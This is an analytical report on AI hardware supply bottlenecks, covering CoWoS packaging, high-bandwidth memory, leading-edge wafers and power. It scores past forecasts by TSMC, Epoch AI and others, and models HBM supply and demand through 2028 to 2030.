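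Share prices also depend on expectations. In *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, Ganglani (2026) reports that SK Hynix's shares were down by just over half from their mid-year peak when the company announced its record third quarter. Ganglani cites fears that AI spending would slow because of delays in building data centres and doubts about returns. A share price doesn't show how much each cause contributed, although only the delays would mean that the bottleneck had moved.

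GPU rental prices show whether working compute is scarce, but not which input is in short supply. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that on-demand prices were rising even for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. Old GPUs normally get cheaper as better ones arrive, so this is strong evidence of a general shortage.

Idle inventory can fill that gap, because parts pile up while they wait for the missing one:

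| Binding input | What piles up |
|---|---|
| Processor wafers | HBM stacks |
| HBM | Processor dies |
| Packaging | Both processor dies and HBM stacks |
| Interconnect | Finished accelerators |
| Powered sites | Complete racks |

Inventory and rental prices are most useful together. If racks are in storage while rents are high, operators probably lack powered sites, but if rents are falling, customers may want less compute. Amazon was storing racks in 2026 while B200 rents were high, so a lack of power explains those racks better than weak demand does.

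Idle inventory should be the first sign that the bottleneck has moved, since it starts to grow as soon as the supply of one input exceeds what the others can support. In the hypothetical example from the previous section, 10 percent more HBM makes powered sites the limit on working compute, and 25,000 accelerators a month go into storage. If buyers have agreed to pay $1,300 a stack for the whole year, memory makers still sell every stack at that price, and their margins don't change. HBM prices might not change until the next annual negotiation.

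Outsiders see only part of this inventory. The public learned of Amazon's racks through internal emails. Finished chips can also sit idle for unrelated reasons, as NVIDIA's H200s did when the company lacked export approval. TSMC sends staff to US data centres to check construction progress and power supply, according to 张. Its stock of wafers and other goods fell from 87 to 82 days' worth in the third quarter, which is weak evidence against a large stockpile of processor dies waiting for HBM. But customers may hold such dies themselves, and companies rarely publish separate figures for unused dies and HBM stacks. If the bottleneck moved from memory to processor wafers, the first public sign might therefore be customers offering to pay for TSMC's fabs.

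## Forecasts of the bottleneck since 2023 and how they turned out

The main bottleneck on AI chip production moved from packaging to memory in 2025, and by 2026 analysts no longer agreed on where it was. Companies and researchers made forecasts for specific dates during this period, and the accuracy of those forecasts gives some idea of how far to trust the current ones, which run to 2027 and 2030.

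### What ran short, and when

The shortage began in packaging. In July 2023, TSMC's C.C. Wei said in the *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023) that the company could make enough processor wafers for AI customers but not enough CoWoS packaging to meet all their demand.

Estimates of who used each component start in 2024. Epoch AI concludes that packaging was the main bottleneck until early 2025 and that memory was the main bottleneck after that. It finds that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging output in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share then fell to 80–85 percent as TSMC added packaging lines. Their share of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) jumped in the first quarter of 2025, and they used nearly all of the HBM supply in the second half of the year. They used only about 11 percent of leading-edge wafers in 2024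 and 2025.

This sequence is probably right, but the shares alone don't prove it. If only AI chips use a component, AI companies will take nearly 100 percent of it even when there is plenty. Showing a shortage also requires evidence that buyers wanted more. For packaging, TrendForce's *TSMC’s CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (2024) reports that TSMC expected demand to exceed supply even after doubling capacity in both 2024 and 2025. For memory, all three HBM makers had effectively sold out.

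Part of the jump in the four US designers' share in early 2025 came from the loss of Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone. By Micron's figures, the entire HBM market averaged $1.5 billion a month that year. New US export controls then largely closed the Chinese market. That by itself would have left more HBM for everyone else, but HBM became scarcer for the four US designers because their own demand grew so quickly.

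The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI infers the number of chips from company revenue, and it relies on outside estimates of CoWoS capacity because TSMC doesn't publish figures. It measures HBM in dollars, so if its assumed price is 10 percent too high, the share will be 10 percent too high. Errors of this size are too small to erase the contrast between wafers and the other two components, but they make it hard to say in which quarter memory overtook packaging. The estimates also don't cover electricity or data centres, so they can't show whether chips or power limited the compute in service.

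The evidence for 2026 conflicts. In January, Wei said cloud companies had told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, TSMC, 2026). In March, Chiam and colleagues ranked N3 wafers as the first bottleneck and memory as the next, and described packaging as easing. In May, Epoch AI still named memory as the bottleneck. In July, Wei said packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (TSMC transcript, 2026). By September, N3, N2 and CoWoS were all in short supply, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Amazon, meanwhile, was storing racks it could not power.

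A wafer shortage alone doesn't easily explain Wei's July remark. An analyst had asked about EMIB-T, a competing packaging technology from Intel. Wei welcomed it because extra packaging elsewhere would help TSMC sell more wafers. That makes sense only if TSMC had, or expected to have, wafers it couldn't package. Wei may have been playing down a competitor, but his answer suggests that packaging was limiting at least some customers. Most likely, several inputs were close to binding and different companies ran into different ones.

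### TSMC's dates for the end of the packaging shortage

TSMC had better information about packaging than anyone else, yet it repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when the shortage would end. In July 2023, Wei expected the shortage to ease "probably towards the end of" 2024. That September, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, also predicted that it would end in 2024, according to PCIM's *TSMC CEO predicts chip shortages through 2025*.

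By January 2024, Wei thought the shortage would probably last into 2025 (Insider Monkey, *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). In July 2024 he hoped to reach a balance "in 2025 or 2026". Two years later, packaging was still in short supply. When an analyst asked whether supply would fall short even at the end of 2027, Wei didn't give a date, but he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip before then.

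TSMC didn't miss these dates by building too little packaging. It had promised to double CoWoS capacity in 2024, and it did better than that. Epoch AI uses these outside estimates of capacity, from which the growth figures follow by taking the middle of each range:

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | About 2.6-fold |
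| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | About 1.9-fold |

Capacity grew nearly fivefold in two years, yet the shortage lasted longer than forecast, so the error must have been mostly in underestimating demand. In mid-2023, AI processors accounted for about 6 percent of TSMC's revenue, and the company expected that share to reach the low teens. In 2025, AI accelerators accounted for a high-teens percentage of revenue, although the two categories may not match exactly. Liu had warned analysts in 2023 that TSMC couldn't extrapolate from the sudden rise in AI demand, or even predict how demand would develop in 2024.

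TSMC has continued to raise its demand forecasts. In January 2026 it predicted that revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a mid-to-high-50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. In July, Wei said growth looked stronger than that, but he declined to give a new number because the number kept rising.

### Forecasts that power would come first

In early 2024, some prominent buyers of AI chips expected electricity to become the main problem soon. Elon Musk told a Bosch conference that companies wouldn't find enough electricity to run all their chips in 2025. In April, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the GPU shortage was easing and that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

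Musk's prediction came true for at least one company, since Microsoft had chips in late 2025 that it couldn't plug in, but it looks wrong for the industry as a whole. When Wei asked cloud companies about power, they told him they had started working on it five or six years earlier and that he should solve the silicon shortage first. TSMC also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems and found no serious problem. This is decent evidence, but the cloud companies wanted TSMC to build more fabs, and admitting to a power shortage would have weakened their case.

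Epoch AI made a more careful version of the power forecast in August 2024. It asked whether the compute used for the largest AI training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. For each possible limit, it estimated the largest run that would be feasible by then, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
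|---|---|
| Power, using many US data centres | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chip manufacturing | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Delays in passing data between chips | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible, and that power would be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Its ranges for power and chips overlap so much that this order is only a weak prediction. The order also depends on a deliberately conservative assumption that US power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts expected.

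The forecast is also about one company's largest training run, which needs a lot of power in one country, possibly split across a few sites, while total AI compute can be spread across the world. Power could therefore limit the largest training run in 2030 while chips limit total compute, or the other way round.

Two later reports mention power without predicting that it will be the binding constraint. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) forecasts that the installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year, and lists shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, says that bottlenecks in data or energy could slow AI progress before 2030. Both statements could still be true if memory or wafers turned out to be the limit.

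### Forecasts about chip components

Epoch AI's 2024 report was more accurate about components. It named packaging and HBM as the current limits on chip production and said that wafers were unlikely to be the main limit in the immediate future. This held through 2025. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that AI chips would take over TSMC's leading-edge nodes, but left this scenario out of its main forecast, which assumed that data-centre GPUs would use around 20 percent of leading-edge wafers.

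Dean made a similar prediction in *Compute Forecast* (April 2025), which supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. He expected packaging and HBM capacity to double every year, but reduced this by a factor of 1.2 a year because newer chips are harder to make. He therefore forecast that chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year for three years.

Dean thought wafers were "very unlikely" to become the bottleneck in that time. He calculated that even if AI chip output doubled every year, the chips would need no more than about 40 percent of TSMC's N5 and N3 capacity by 2027. N5 is the older 5-nanometre class that NVIDIA used before Rubin.

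The problem is that Dean added the two nodes together. N3 brought in 24 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue in 2025 and N5 brought in 36 percent, so 40 percent of the combined total equals all of N3. Dean knew that Rubin would probably use N3. If every major AI chip moves to that node, AI companies can run out of N3 wafers while plenty of N5 capacity still goes to other customers. TSMC can convert some N5 lines to N3, but it can't convert all of them quickly. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will use just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026, counting CPUs and networking chips as well as accelerators.

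Chiam and colleagues took the opposite view in March 2026, writing that the industry was "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", by which they meant a shortage of both processor wafers and memory. They expected TSMC to fall short of demand for N3 for the next two years because it first had to build more cleanrooms. Wafers and memory did remain scarce that year, but Wei's July statement contradicts their view that packaging was easing.

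The table scores the forecasts as of early December 2026. "Undecided" means that the horizon hasn't passed.

| Forecaster | Date | Claim | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | July 2023 | CoWoS shortage eases | Late 2024 | Wrong |
| TSMC | July 2023 | CoWoS capacity doubles | 2024 | Right, and too low |
| TSMC | January 2024 | CoWoS shortage lasts into 2025 | 2025 | Right |
| Elon Musk | Early 2024 | Too little electricity to run all AI chips | 2025 | True of some companies, probably wrong as an account of the main bottleneck |
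| TSMC | July 2024 | CoWoS supply and demand balance | 2025 or 2026 | Almost certainly wrong |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Packaging and HBM limit chip output, wafers don't | Near term | Right through 2025 |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Power limits the largest training runs first, then chips | 2030 | Undecided |
| Dean | April 2025 | Packaging and HBM limit chip output | Early 2028 | Undecided, right for 2025 |
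| Dean | April 2025 | Wafers very unlikely to limit chip output | Early 2028 | Undecided, but doubtful |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | Installed AI compute grows 2.3-fold a year | 2030 | Undecided |
| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Data or energy could slow progress | 2030 | Undecided, and too loose to score |
| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | N3 wafers stay short | Early 2028 | Undecided, right so far |
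| Chiam and colleagues | March 2026 | Packaging is easing | 2026 | Wrong by July, on Wei's account |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Memory remains the bottleneck | End of 2027 | Undecided |

### Why the forecasts missed

Assuming that the current bottleneck will persist is a passable way to forecast over short periods. Someone who each summer named the current bottleneck as next summer's would have been right about 2024, when packaging still came first, and wrong about 2025, when memory had taken over. Analysts disagree about whether the method would have been right for 2026. Epoch AI did better in 2024 by naming both packaging and HBM, although naming two inputs also makes it easier to be right. TSMC, by contrast, repeatedly underestimated how long the current shortage would last.

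Forecasters underestimated packaging growth more consistently, at least until 2025. Epoch AI's 2024 report projected 33,000 to 35,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of that year, and cited TSMC's plan to expand capacity by 60 percent a year through 2026. These figures imply about 54,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, but the later estimates were around 70,000. Dean noticed that TSMC had already beaten its plan, and avoided this error by assuming that capacity would double each year. It grew 1.9-fold in 2025.

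Neither Epoch AI's 2024 report nor Dean's forecast predicted a shortage of ordinary DRAM, although Epoch AI noted in 2024 that much of the growth in HBM came from moving capacity away from other DRAM. HBM uses far more wafer capacity per bit, so this shift was bound to cause a shortage unless makers added wafers quickly or demand fell. The omission matters because AI servers also need ordinary DRAM.

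SemiAnalysis was earlier than most to identify the shift of memory from consumer products to servers and HBM. Chiam and colleagues say the firm had pointed to it since the second half of 2025. But the four chip designers were already taking nearly all HBM by then, so the firm was promptly describing current conditions more than making a long-range forecast.

Epoch AI and Dean both correctly named packaging and HBM as the limits, but the evidence suggests they were less accurate about total growth in 2025. If capacity rose steadily between the year-end estimates, TSMC had about twice as much CoWoS capacity on average in 2025 as in 2024. That increase was at or just above the top of Epoch AI's range for growth in GPU production, which was 30 to 100 percent a year. Dean had forecast a 64 percent increase in the total area of AI chips.

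CoWoS capacity is only a rough measure of chip output, because yields vary and newer packages are larger, and one year is a short test. But at least through the end of 2025, forecasters seem to have underestimated growth more often than they misidentified the next bottleneck. The main exception is their confidence that wafers would stay plentiful, which may prove to be their most serious mistake.

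### Who gains from a forecast

Most of these forecasters had some financial interest in the subject. TSMC loses money if it builds too much, so it has good reason to be cautious about demand. Wei said in January 2026 that investing $52 to $56 billion carelessly would be a "big disaster". Telling customers that a shortage will soon end may also discourage them from trying a competitor. Both incentives favour predicting an early end to shortages, and the dates TSMC predicted were too early.

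Buyers have the opposite incentive, to overstate demand, because suppliers build more capacity when they expect more demand. Wei joked in July that all his customers told him the truth about their demand, but that the truths added together were not the truth. TSMC therefore discounts its customers' forecasts, and in 2023 it evidently discounted them too much.

SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions and its own models of chip supply. The March article draws heavily on those models and puts its discussion of data centres and power behind a paywall. Dramatic shortages are good for that business, but so is a record of accurate forecasts. Musk's companies include Tesla, which sells large batteries for power grids. Google DeepMind commissioned *AI in 2030*, and Google designs AI chips and buys enormous amounts of computing equipment, but Epoch AI states that the conclusions are its own. Dean had no obvious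 product to sell. He might have been tempted to exaggerate chip production to fit a scenario of rapid AI progress, but his estimate for 2025 was probably too low.

These interests don't explain the forecasts' accuracy very well. TSMC had the most at stake and the best data, yet the dates it predicted were among the least accurate forecasts. Epoch AI and Dean relied on published figures, many of them from suppliers, and did better at identifying the scarce components.

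Forecasts can also change the outcome, because suppliers act on them. In 2023, TSMC believed it had enough wafers and too little packaging capacity. It then expanded packaging capacity nearly fivefold in two years, while its total capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to Chiam and colleagues. These choices helped relieve the packaging shortage and probably made the later wafer shortage worse.

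In October 2026, TSMC responded to the wafer shortage by announcing an additional N3 fab in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, 张 reports. If the fab opens on time, it could end the N3 shortage soon after the two years that Chiam and colleagues forecast it would last.

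## High-bandwidth memory: planned supply and projected demand to 2030

Most of the DRAM plants now planned or under construction will produce little before 2028. Whether high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still limits AI compute then will depend on how much of the new capacity memory makers devote to HBM and how many accelerators their customers want to equip with it.

### From DRAM wafers to HBM stacks

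The supply of HBM is a product of four quantities:

HBM supply = DRAM wafers × HBM's share of wafers × gigabytes of good dies per wafer × stacking yield

OpenAI secured up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month in 2025, about 40 percent of world output, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. This implies world output of roughly 2.25 million wafers a month.

HBM's share of DRAM can be estimated from SemiAnalysis figures for the memory that a fall in phone and PC sales would release. Chiam and colleagues equate 27.7 billion gigabits with 7 percent of all DRAM demand in 2026 and nearly 80 percent of HBM demand. This implies total demand of about 49 billion gigabytes and HBM demand of about 4.4 billion, or 9 percent. Since HBM takes three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as other DRAM, it needs 22 to 28 percent of the wafers, or 500,000 to 630,000 a month.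 Each of those wafers yields roughly 580 to 720 gigabytes of HBM, enough for two Rubin GPUs. These figures are rough because they combine estimates from different sources and assume that output equals demand.

Part of the wafer trade ratio comes from the size of the dies. Every DRAM die in a stack except the top one needs space for through-silicon vias (TSVs), the vertical connections that carry signals and power to the die above. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) report in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that SK Hynix's HBM3 die stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, while its ordinary DDR4 die stores 0.296. The same data therefore takes 1.85 times the area in HBM.

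Stacking adds further losses. A stack of twelve DRAM dies on a base die has twelve bonds, and in the simplest model one bad bond ruins the whole stack. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of twelve-high stacks work, compared with 92 percent of eight-high stacks. At 98 percent per bond, the figures drop to 78 and 85 percent.

Even with 99 percent bonds, area and stacking together explain a ratio of only about 2.1. To reach three, HBM dies must also fail more often before stacking:

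trade ratio = area per bit ÷ (stacking yield × die yield relative to ordinary DRAM) = 1.85 ÷ (0.89 × 0.69) ≈ 3

The 0.69 is only the value needed to make the calculation balance, but it is consistent with the view of Patel and colleagues that HBM makers lose more at the wafer stage than in stacking. One reason is that the vias must deliver enough power to the top of the stack.

Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four with HBM4 and to rise again with HBM4E in 2027. Micron also says it increases with every generation. Neither gives a full breakdown of the causes. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E, which take up space on the die, and NVIDIA's speed requirements cause more parts to fail. If the area per bit stayed the same, the combined yield would have to fall from 61 to 46 percent of ordinary DRAM's to produce a ratio of four, so larger dies are probably part of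 the explanation.

Newer manufacturing processes, by contrast, fit more bits on each wafer. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) report in *Memory Mania* that Samsung's newest DRAM process, 1c, gives about 70 percent more bits per wafer than 1a, which is two generations older, if yields are equal. But yields on a new process start low, so the gain takes time to arrive. DRAM density has only doubled over the past decade, or about 7 percent a year. Makers therefore need new buildings if they are to increase output much faster than that.

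### The announced plants

SK Hynix has the largest set of dated plans. Its board approved a second fab at Yongin, Y2, in August 2026 (권, 2026, *SK하이닉스, 용인 Y2·청주 M17에 54조원 투자*). The 54 trillion won investment it announced that day includes 19.1 trillion for M17, a fab that will make NAND flash for storage, not HBM. Y2's first cleanroom is scheduled for June 2029 (凤凰网, 2026, *SK海力士砸54万亿韩元新建两座晶圆厂*).

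Samsung has cleared an old NAND line at Hwaseong to make room for DRAM, according to Chen (2026) in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines*. In July it was preparing tool orders for its P5 fab, Yu (2026) reports in *Samsung preps multi-billion-dollar P5 orders as AI boom speeds up memory demand*. P5 should contribute in 2028, according to Borecraft's blog post *DRAM capacity and equipment spending trends*. An HBM expansion at Onyang should follow in 2029, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung to break ground on Onyang HBM expansion in October*.

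Most of Micron's dates come from Evertiq, but the date for its Tongluo site in Taiwan comes from MarketBeat. Micron now expects the first wafers from ID1, its first Idaho fab, in mid-2027. In September 2025, it expected them in the second half of that year.

The table leaves out plants that make only NAND. Memory makers seldom publish wafer numbers for individual sites, so a dash marks missing figures.

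| Company and site | Planned capacity | First output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M15X, Cheongju | About 10,000 wafers a month at the start | Early 2026 | Full capacity expected by the end of 2026 |
| SK Hynix Y1, Yongin | First tools for 20,000 wafers a month, reportedly 300,000 when complete | 2027 | First cleanroom due in February 2027 |
| SK Hynix Y2, Yongin | – | After June 2029 | Approved, with construction from July 2027 |
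| Samsung, Hwaseong | General-purpose DRAM up about 15 percent by the end of 2026 | 2026 | Old NAND line removed |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | – | 2028 | Tool orders in preparation in July 2026 |
| Samsung, Onyang | – | 2029 | Ground-breaking planned for October 2026 |
| Micron ID1, Idaho | – | Mid-2027 | Under construction |
| Micron, Tongluo | Existing site of 300,000 square feet | Late 2027 or 2028 | Acquisition of an existing site |
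| Micron, Japan | – | Second half of 2028 | Expansion of an existing operation |
| Micron ID2, Idaho | – | Late 2028 | Design work began in 2025 |
| Micron, New York | – | 2030 | Ground broken in January 2026 |
| CXMT, China | TSV capacity forecast to match Micron's by the end of 2025 | 2025 (forecast) | Starting with HBM2, an old generation |

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The HBM entries in the table are forecasts that Patel and colleagues made in August 2025. Leading accelerators use HBM3E or HBM4, so CXMT's HBM is unlikely to reach NVIDIA or Google soon. Its ordinary DRAM could matter more, because if phone and PC makers bought more of it, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron could move wafers to HBM. CSIS reports that Apple has asked for permission to make limited use of Chinese memory, but the three larger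 makers oppose the idea.

### Cleanrooms, tools and approved stacks

A new cleanroom takes time to fill with tools. SK Hynix opened M15X in October 2025 and expects it to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, about 14 months later, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

Yongin's first fab, Y1, will also start small. SK Hynix's first tool orders for it cover about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* (2026). This is less than 1 percent of world DRAM output and about 7 percent of the fab's reported final capacity.

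An ordinary DRAM line also needs extra machines to make HBM. Etchers cut the vias, deposition and plating tools fill them, and grinders thin the wafer until the vias show on the other side. Other tools add tiny metal bumps to both faces. In 2025, Patel and colleagues called the shortage of these TSV tools the main obstacle to converting DRAM lines to HBM. The industry therefore often measures HBM capacity by how many wafers can go through the TSV steps.

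Stacking then needs bonding machines, which SK Hynix for years bought only from Hanmi. In April 2025, after SK Hynix ordered from a rival, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers. Patel and colleagues estimated that without them, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main HBM products within months, if not weeks. The engineers returned after SK Hynix placed a small new order. SK Hynix now has other suppliers, but a DRAM maker with plenty of wafers can still lose its HBM output if it cannot keep its bonding machines running.

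The base die can be scarce too. Samsung makes its HBM4 base dies on a 4-nanometre process. *Samsung pitches 5nm as HBM4, Nvidia orders push 4nm lines to full capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that those lines are likely to stay full through 2027 because they also make inference chips for NVIDIA. Stacks that fail a customer's approval tests may count in a factory's output figures without adding to the supply for that customer's accelerators.

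Despite these delays, Counterpoint Research forecasts that DRAM capacity will rise 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, with the expansion arriving more than six months earlier than it had expected (Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 38*). Micron expects the industry's DRAM shipments, measured in bits, to grow by a percentage in the low twenties in both 2027 and 2028. Growth of 22 percent a year would raise shipments by 49 percent over the two years.

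The two forecasts may not measure the same thing, although their figures are almost identical. If Counterpoint's 50 percent refers to wafers, the industry would have to add about 1.1 million wafers a month, nearly four times the reported final size of Y1, and denser chips would raise the growth in bits above 50 percent. If it refers to bits, denser chips would provide part of the increase and the industry would need fewer new buildings.

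### Memory per accelerator

Demand for HBM is the number of accelerators multiplied by the memory on each. NVIDIA's recent chips show why memory per accelerator has become hard to forecast.

| NVIDIA GPU | HBM per package | HBM per compute die |
|---|---|---|
| B200 (Blackwell) | 192 GB | 96 GB |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, original design with four compute dies | 1,024 GB | 256 GB |
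| Rubin Ultra, two dies and twelve-high stacks | 384 GB | 192 GB |
| Rubin Ultra, two dies and eight-high stacks | 256 GB | 128 GB |

The last two rows are partly inferred. CSIS expects a next-generation NVIDIA processor to have 384 gigabytes by 2027, which matches eight stacks of twelve 4-gigabyte dies. With eight dies per stack, the same package would hold 256 gigabytes, less than Rubin, the processor it is meant to replace. The redesign that NVIDIA was reportedly considering in September would therefore halve the memory per compute die from the original plan.

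Google and Amazon use less memory per chip. Google lists 192 gigabytes for its TPU v7, and Amazon lists 96 for Trainium2 and 144 for Trainium3. Chiam and colleagues report that Trainium3 and one version of Google's next TPU, the v8AX, have moved from eight-high to twelve-high stacks, which raises the capacity of each stack by 50 percent if each die holds the same amount of memory.

In 2026, both the number of accelerators and the memory on each have grown. TrendForce estimated that HBM demand in bits would grow by more than 70 percent that year, after more than 130 percent in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. How the 2026 growth splits between the two depends on how much the average accelerator's memory increased:

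| Increase in average HBM per accelerator | Implied increase in accelerator numbers | Memory per chip's share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 34% |
| 30% | 31% | 49% |
| 50% | 13% | 76% |

The last column uses logarithms so the two contributions add to 100 percent. Chiam and colleagues say that memory per chip is the main driver, which would require the average memory per chip to rise by more than 30 percent. That is possible, since NVIDIA, Google and Amazon all moved to larger stacks at about the same time. But NVIDIA was already selling the B300 in 2025, so the average probably rose by less than the 50 percent difference between a B200 and a Rubin.

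Memory per chip may stop increasing after 2026. Rubin has the same amount as Blackwell Ultra, but in March Chiam and colleagues still expected Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much. If NVIDIA chooses either of the smaller designs for Rubin Ultra, almost all of the growth in HBM demand to 2028 will have to come from selling more accelerators.

### A balance for 2028

A simple calculation can show how close supply and demand might be. It is easiest to count DRAM capacity as the amount of ordinary DRAM that all the wafers could make. In 2026 that comes to about 60 billion gigabytes, of which HBM uses a quarter if the trade ratio is 3.5. The other assumptions are:

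- Capacity grows 50 percent by 2028, to 90 billion gigabytes.
- Half of the new capacity goes to HBM.
- The trade ratio rises to four.
- Demand in 2026 equals 15.3 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes each, and the number grows 40 percent a year.

HBM then uses 15 billion gigabytes' worth of capacity in 2026 and 30 billion in 2028:

supply = (15 + 15) ÷ 4 = 7.5 billion gigabytes

demand = 15.3 million × 1.4² × 288 = 8.6 billion gigabytes

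The shortage is 1.1 billion gigabytes, or 13 percent of demand, enough for about 4 million accelerators.

The 40 percent growth rate is a guess. TSMC predicted in January that its AI accelerator revenue would grow by more than half each year, but some of that growth comes from larger and more expensive chips. Micron forecast in December 2025 that the HBM market would grow about 40 percent a year, to $100 billion in 2028 (MarketBeat, 2025), but that forecast is in dollars, so it is weak evidence for growth in gigabytes. At the price reported for 2027, $100 billion would buy only 2.8 billion gigabytes, less than 2026's demand.

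Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, in billions of gigabytes:

| Changed assumption | Supply | Demand | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 8.6 | −1.1 |
| Accelerator numbers grow 30% a year | 7.5 | 7.4 | +0.1 |
| Accelerator numbers grow 55% a year | 7.5 | 10.6 | −3.1 |
| Average accelerator has 256 GB | 7.5 | 7.7 | −0.2 |
| Average accelerator has 336 GB | 7.5 | 10.1 | −2.6 |
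| HBM gets 70% of new capacity | 9.0 | 8.6 | +0.4 |
| Trade ratio stays at 3.5 | 8.6 | 8.6 | About 0 |
| Capacity grows 66% | 8.7 | 8.6 | +0.1 |

Growth in the number of accelerators matters most because it is the least certain. The shortage disappears if that growth is below about 30 percent a year. The threshold rises to 38 percent with 256 gigabytes per accelerator and falls to 21 percent with 336 gigabytes.

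The last row deserves some weight. In the basic calculation, the industry's total bit output rises only 37 percent in two years, because HBM takes so much capacity per bit, whereas Micron forecasts about 49 percent. If half of the new capacity goes to HBM, underlying capacity would have to grow by about 66 percent to reach Micron's figure, and HBM supply would then slightly exceed demand. Counterpoint may expect the same, if its 50 percent refers to wafers.

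A shortage in 2028 still looks somewhat more likely than a surplus. The changes that remove the shortage leave only a small surplus, while faster growth or more memory per chip makes the shortage two or three times as large. The calculation may also understate demand, because it assumes that buyers got all the HBM they wanted in 2026, which they didn't. However, it also assumes enough wafers, packaging and power for 30 million accelerators. If there aren't enough, memory makers could have spare HBM even though buyers want more compute.

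### SK Hynix's forecast of shortage to 2030

SK Hynix is more pessimistic about supply. In July 2026 its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said the memory shortage would be worst in 2027 and last until at least 2030 (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In October the company repeated that it expects demand to exceed supply through 2030.

Kwak made the July forecast on the day SK Hynix's shares began trading on Nasdaq, when the company had an interest in persuading investors that its profits would last. The forecast also helps SK Hynix sell long-term contracts, because customers who expect years of shortage are more willing to commit. By October the company had signed agreements with 14 major customers, typically for five years.

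SK Hynix is also investing in line with its forecast. It plans to spend 35.2 trillion won (about $26 billion) on Y2, and it has brought forward the completion of the whole Yongin site from 2045 to 2033. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports the company as saying that even this will not meet projected demand from AI. A company that privately expected a glut would be unlikely to build so quickly. But SK Hynix has not committed all of the money, because it will spend the Y2 budget in stages until October 2031 and says it will adjust the size and timing of its investment as conditions change.

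The first half of the forecast, that 2027 will be the worst year, fits the construction dates. M15X and the Hwaseong conversion will be running by then, but Y1 and ID1 will only be starting, and most other sites will start later. Micron likewise expects supply to improve gradually in 2028, although it can't say when supply will catch up with demand.

The forecast for 2030 depends much more on demand. SK Hynix now forecasts tight supply much further ahead than it did in October 2025, when it said only that HBM would remain tight in 2027, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix's memory chips sold out through next year upon strong demand* (2025). By 2030, Y1 could be close to full size, and Y2 and Micron's New York fab could be starting production.

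The research firm Omdia forecasts that demand for DRAM and NAND will grow 19 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, according to 凤凰网. If that is measured in bits, supply growing at Micron's rate would slowly close the gap. But forecasts like this may count only the memory that customers manage to buy. SK Hynix expected DRAM demand to grow by around 25 percent in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That is close to the shipment growth Micron expected, according to Dolphin Research, in a year when both companies reported severe shortages.

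SK Hynix is also talking about memory in general. HBM could become plentiful before 2030 while ordinary DRAM stays scarce, if memory makers move too many wafers into HBM. If ordinary DRAM remains more profitable, it could become plentiful while HBM stays scarce.

### Ways to use less HBM

Accelerator designers can respond to a shortage by putting less memory on each chip, as NVIDIA may do with Rubin Ultra. Shorter stacks also waste fewer dies. Moving from twelve-high to eight-high stacks yields about 4 percent more usable DRAM dies if 99 percent of bonds succeed, and about 8 percent more if 98 percent do.

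Hwang argues that such cuts are not a sign of weaker demand for memory. This is probably right as long as HBM supply limits the number of GPUs, because memory makers still sell just as much of it.

Smaller memories constrain AI developers. Patel and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers tend to fill whatever HBM a new chip offers with larger models and longer inputs, and that they relax memory-saving techniques when space is plentiful. Developers could use those techniques more again, for example by storing a model's weights with fewer bits each, which lets the same model fit in less memory, though often with some loss of quality.

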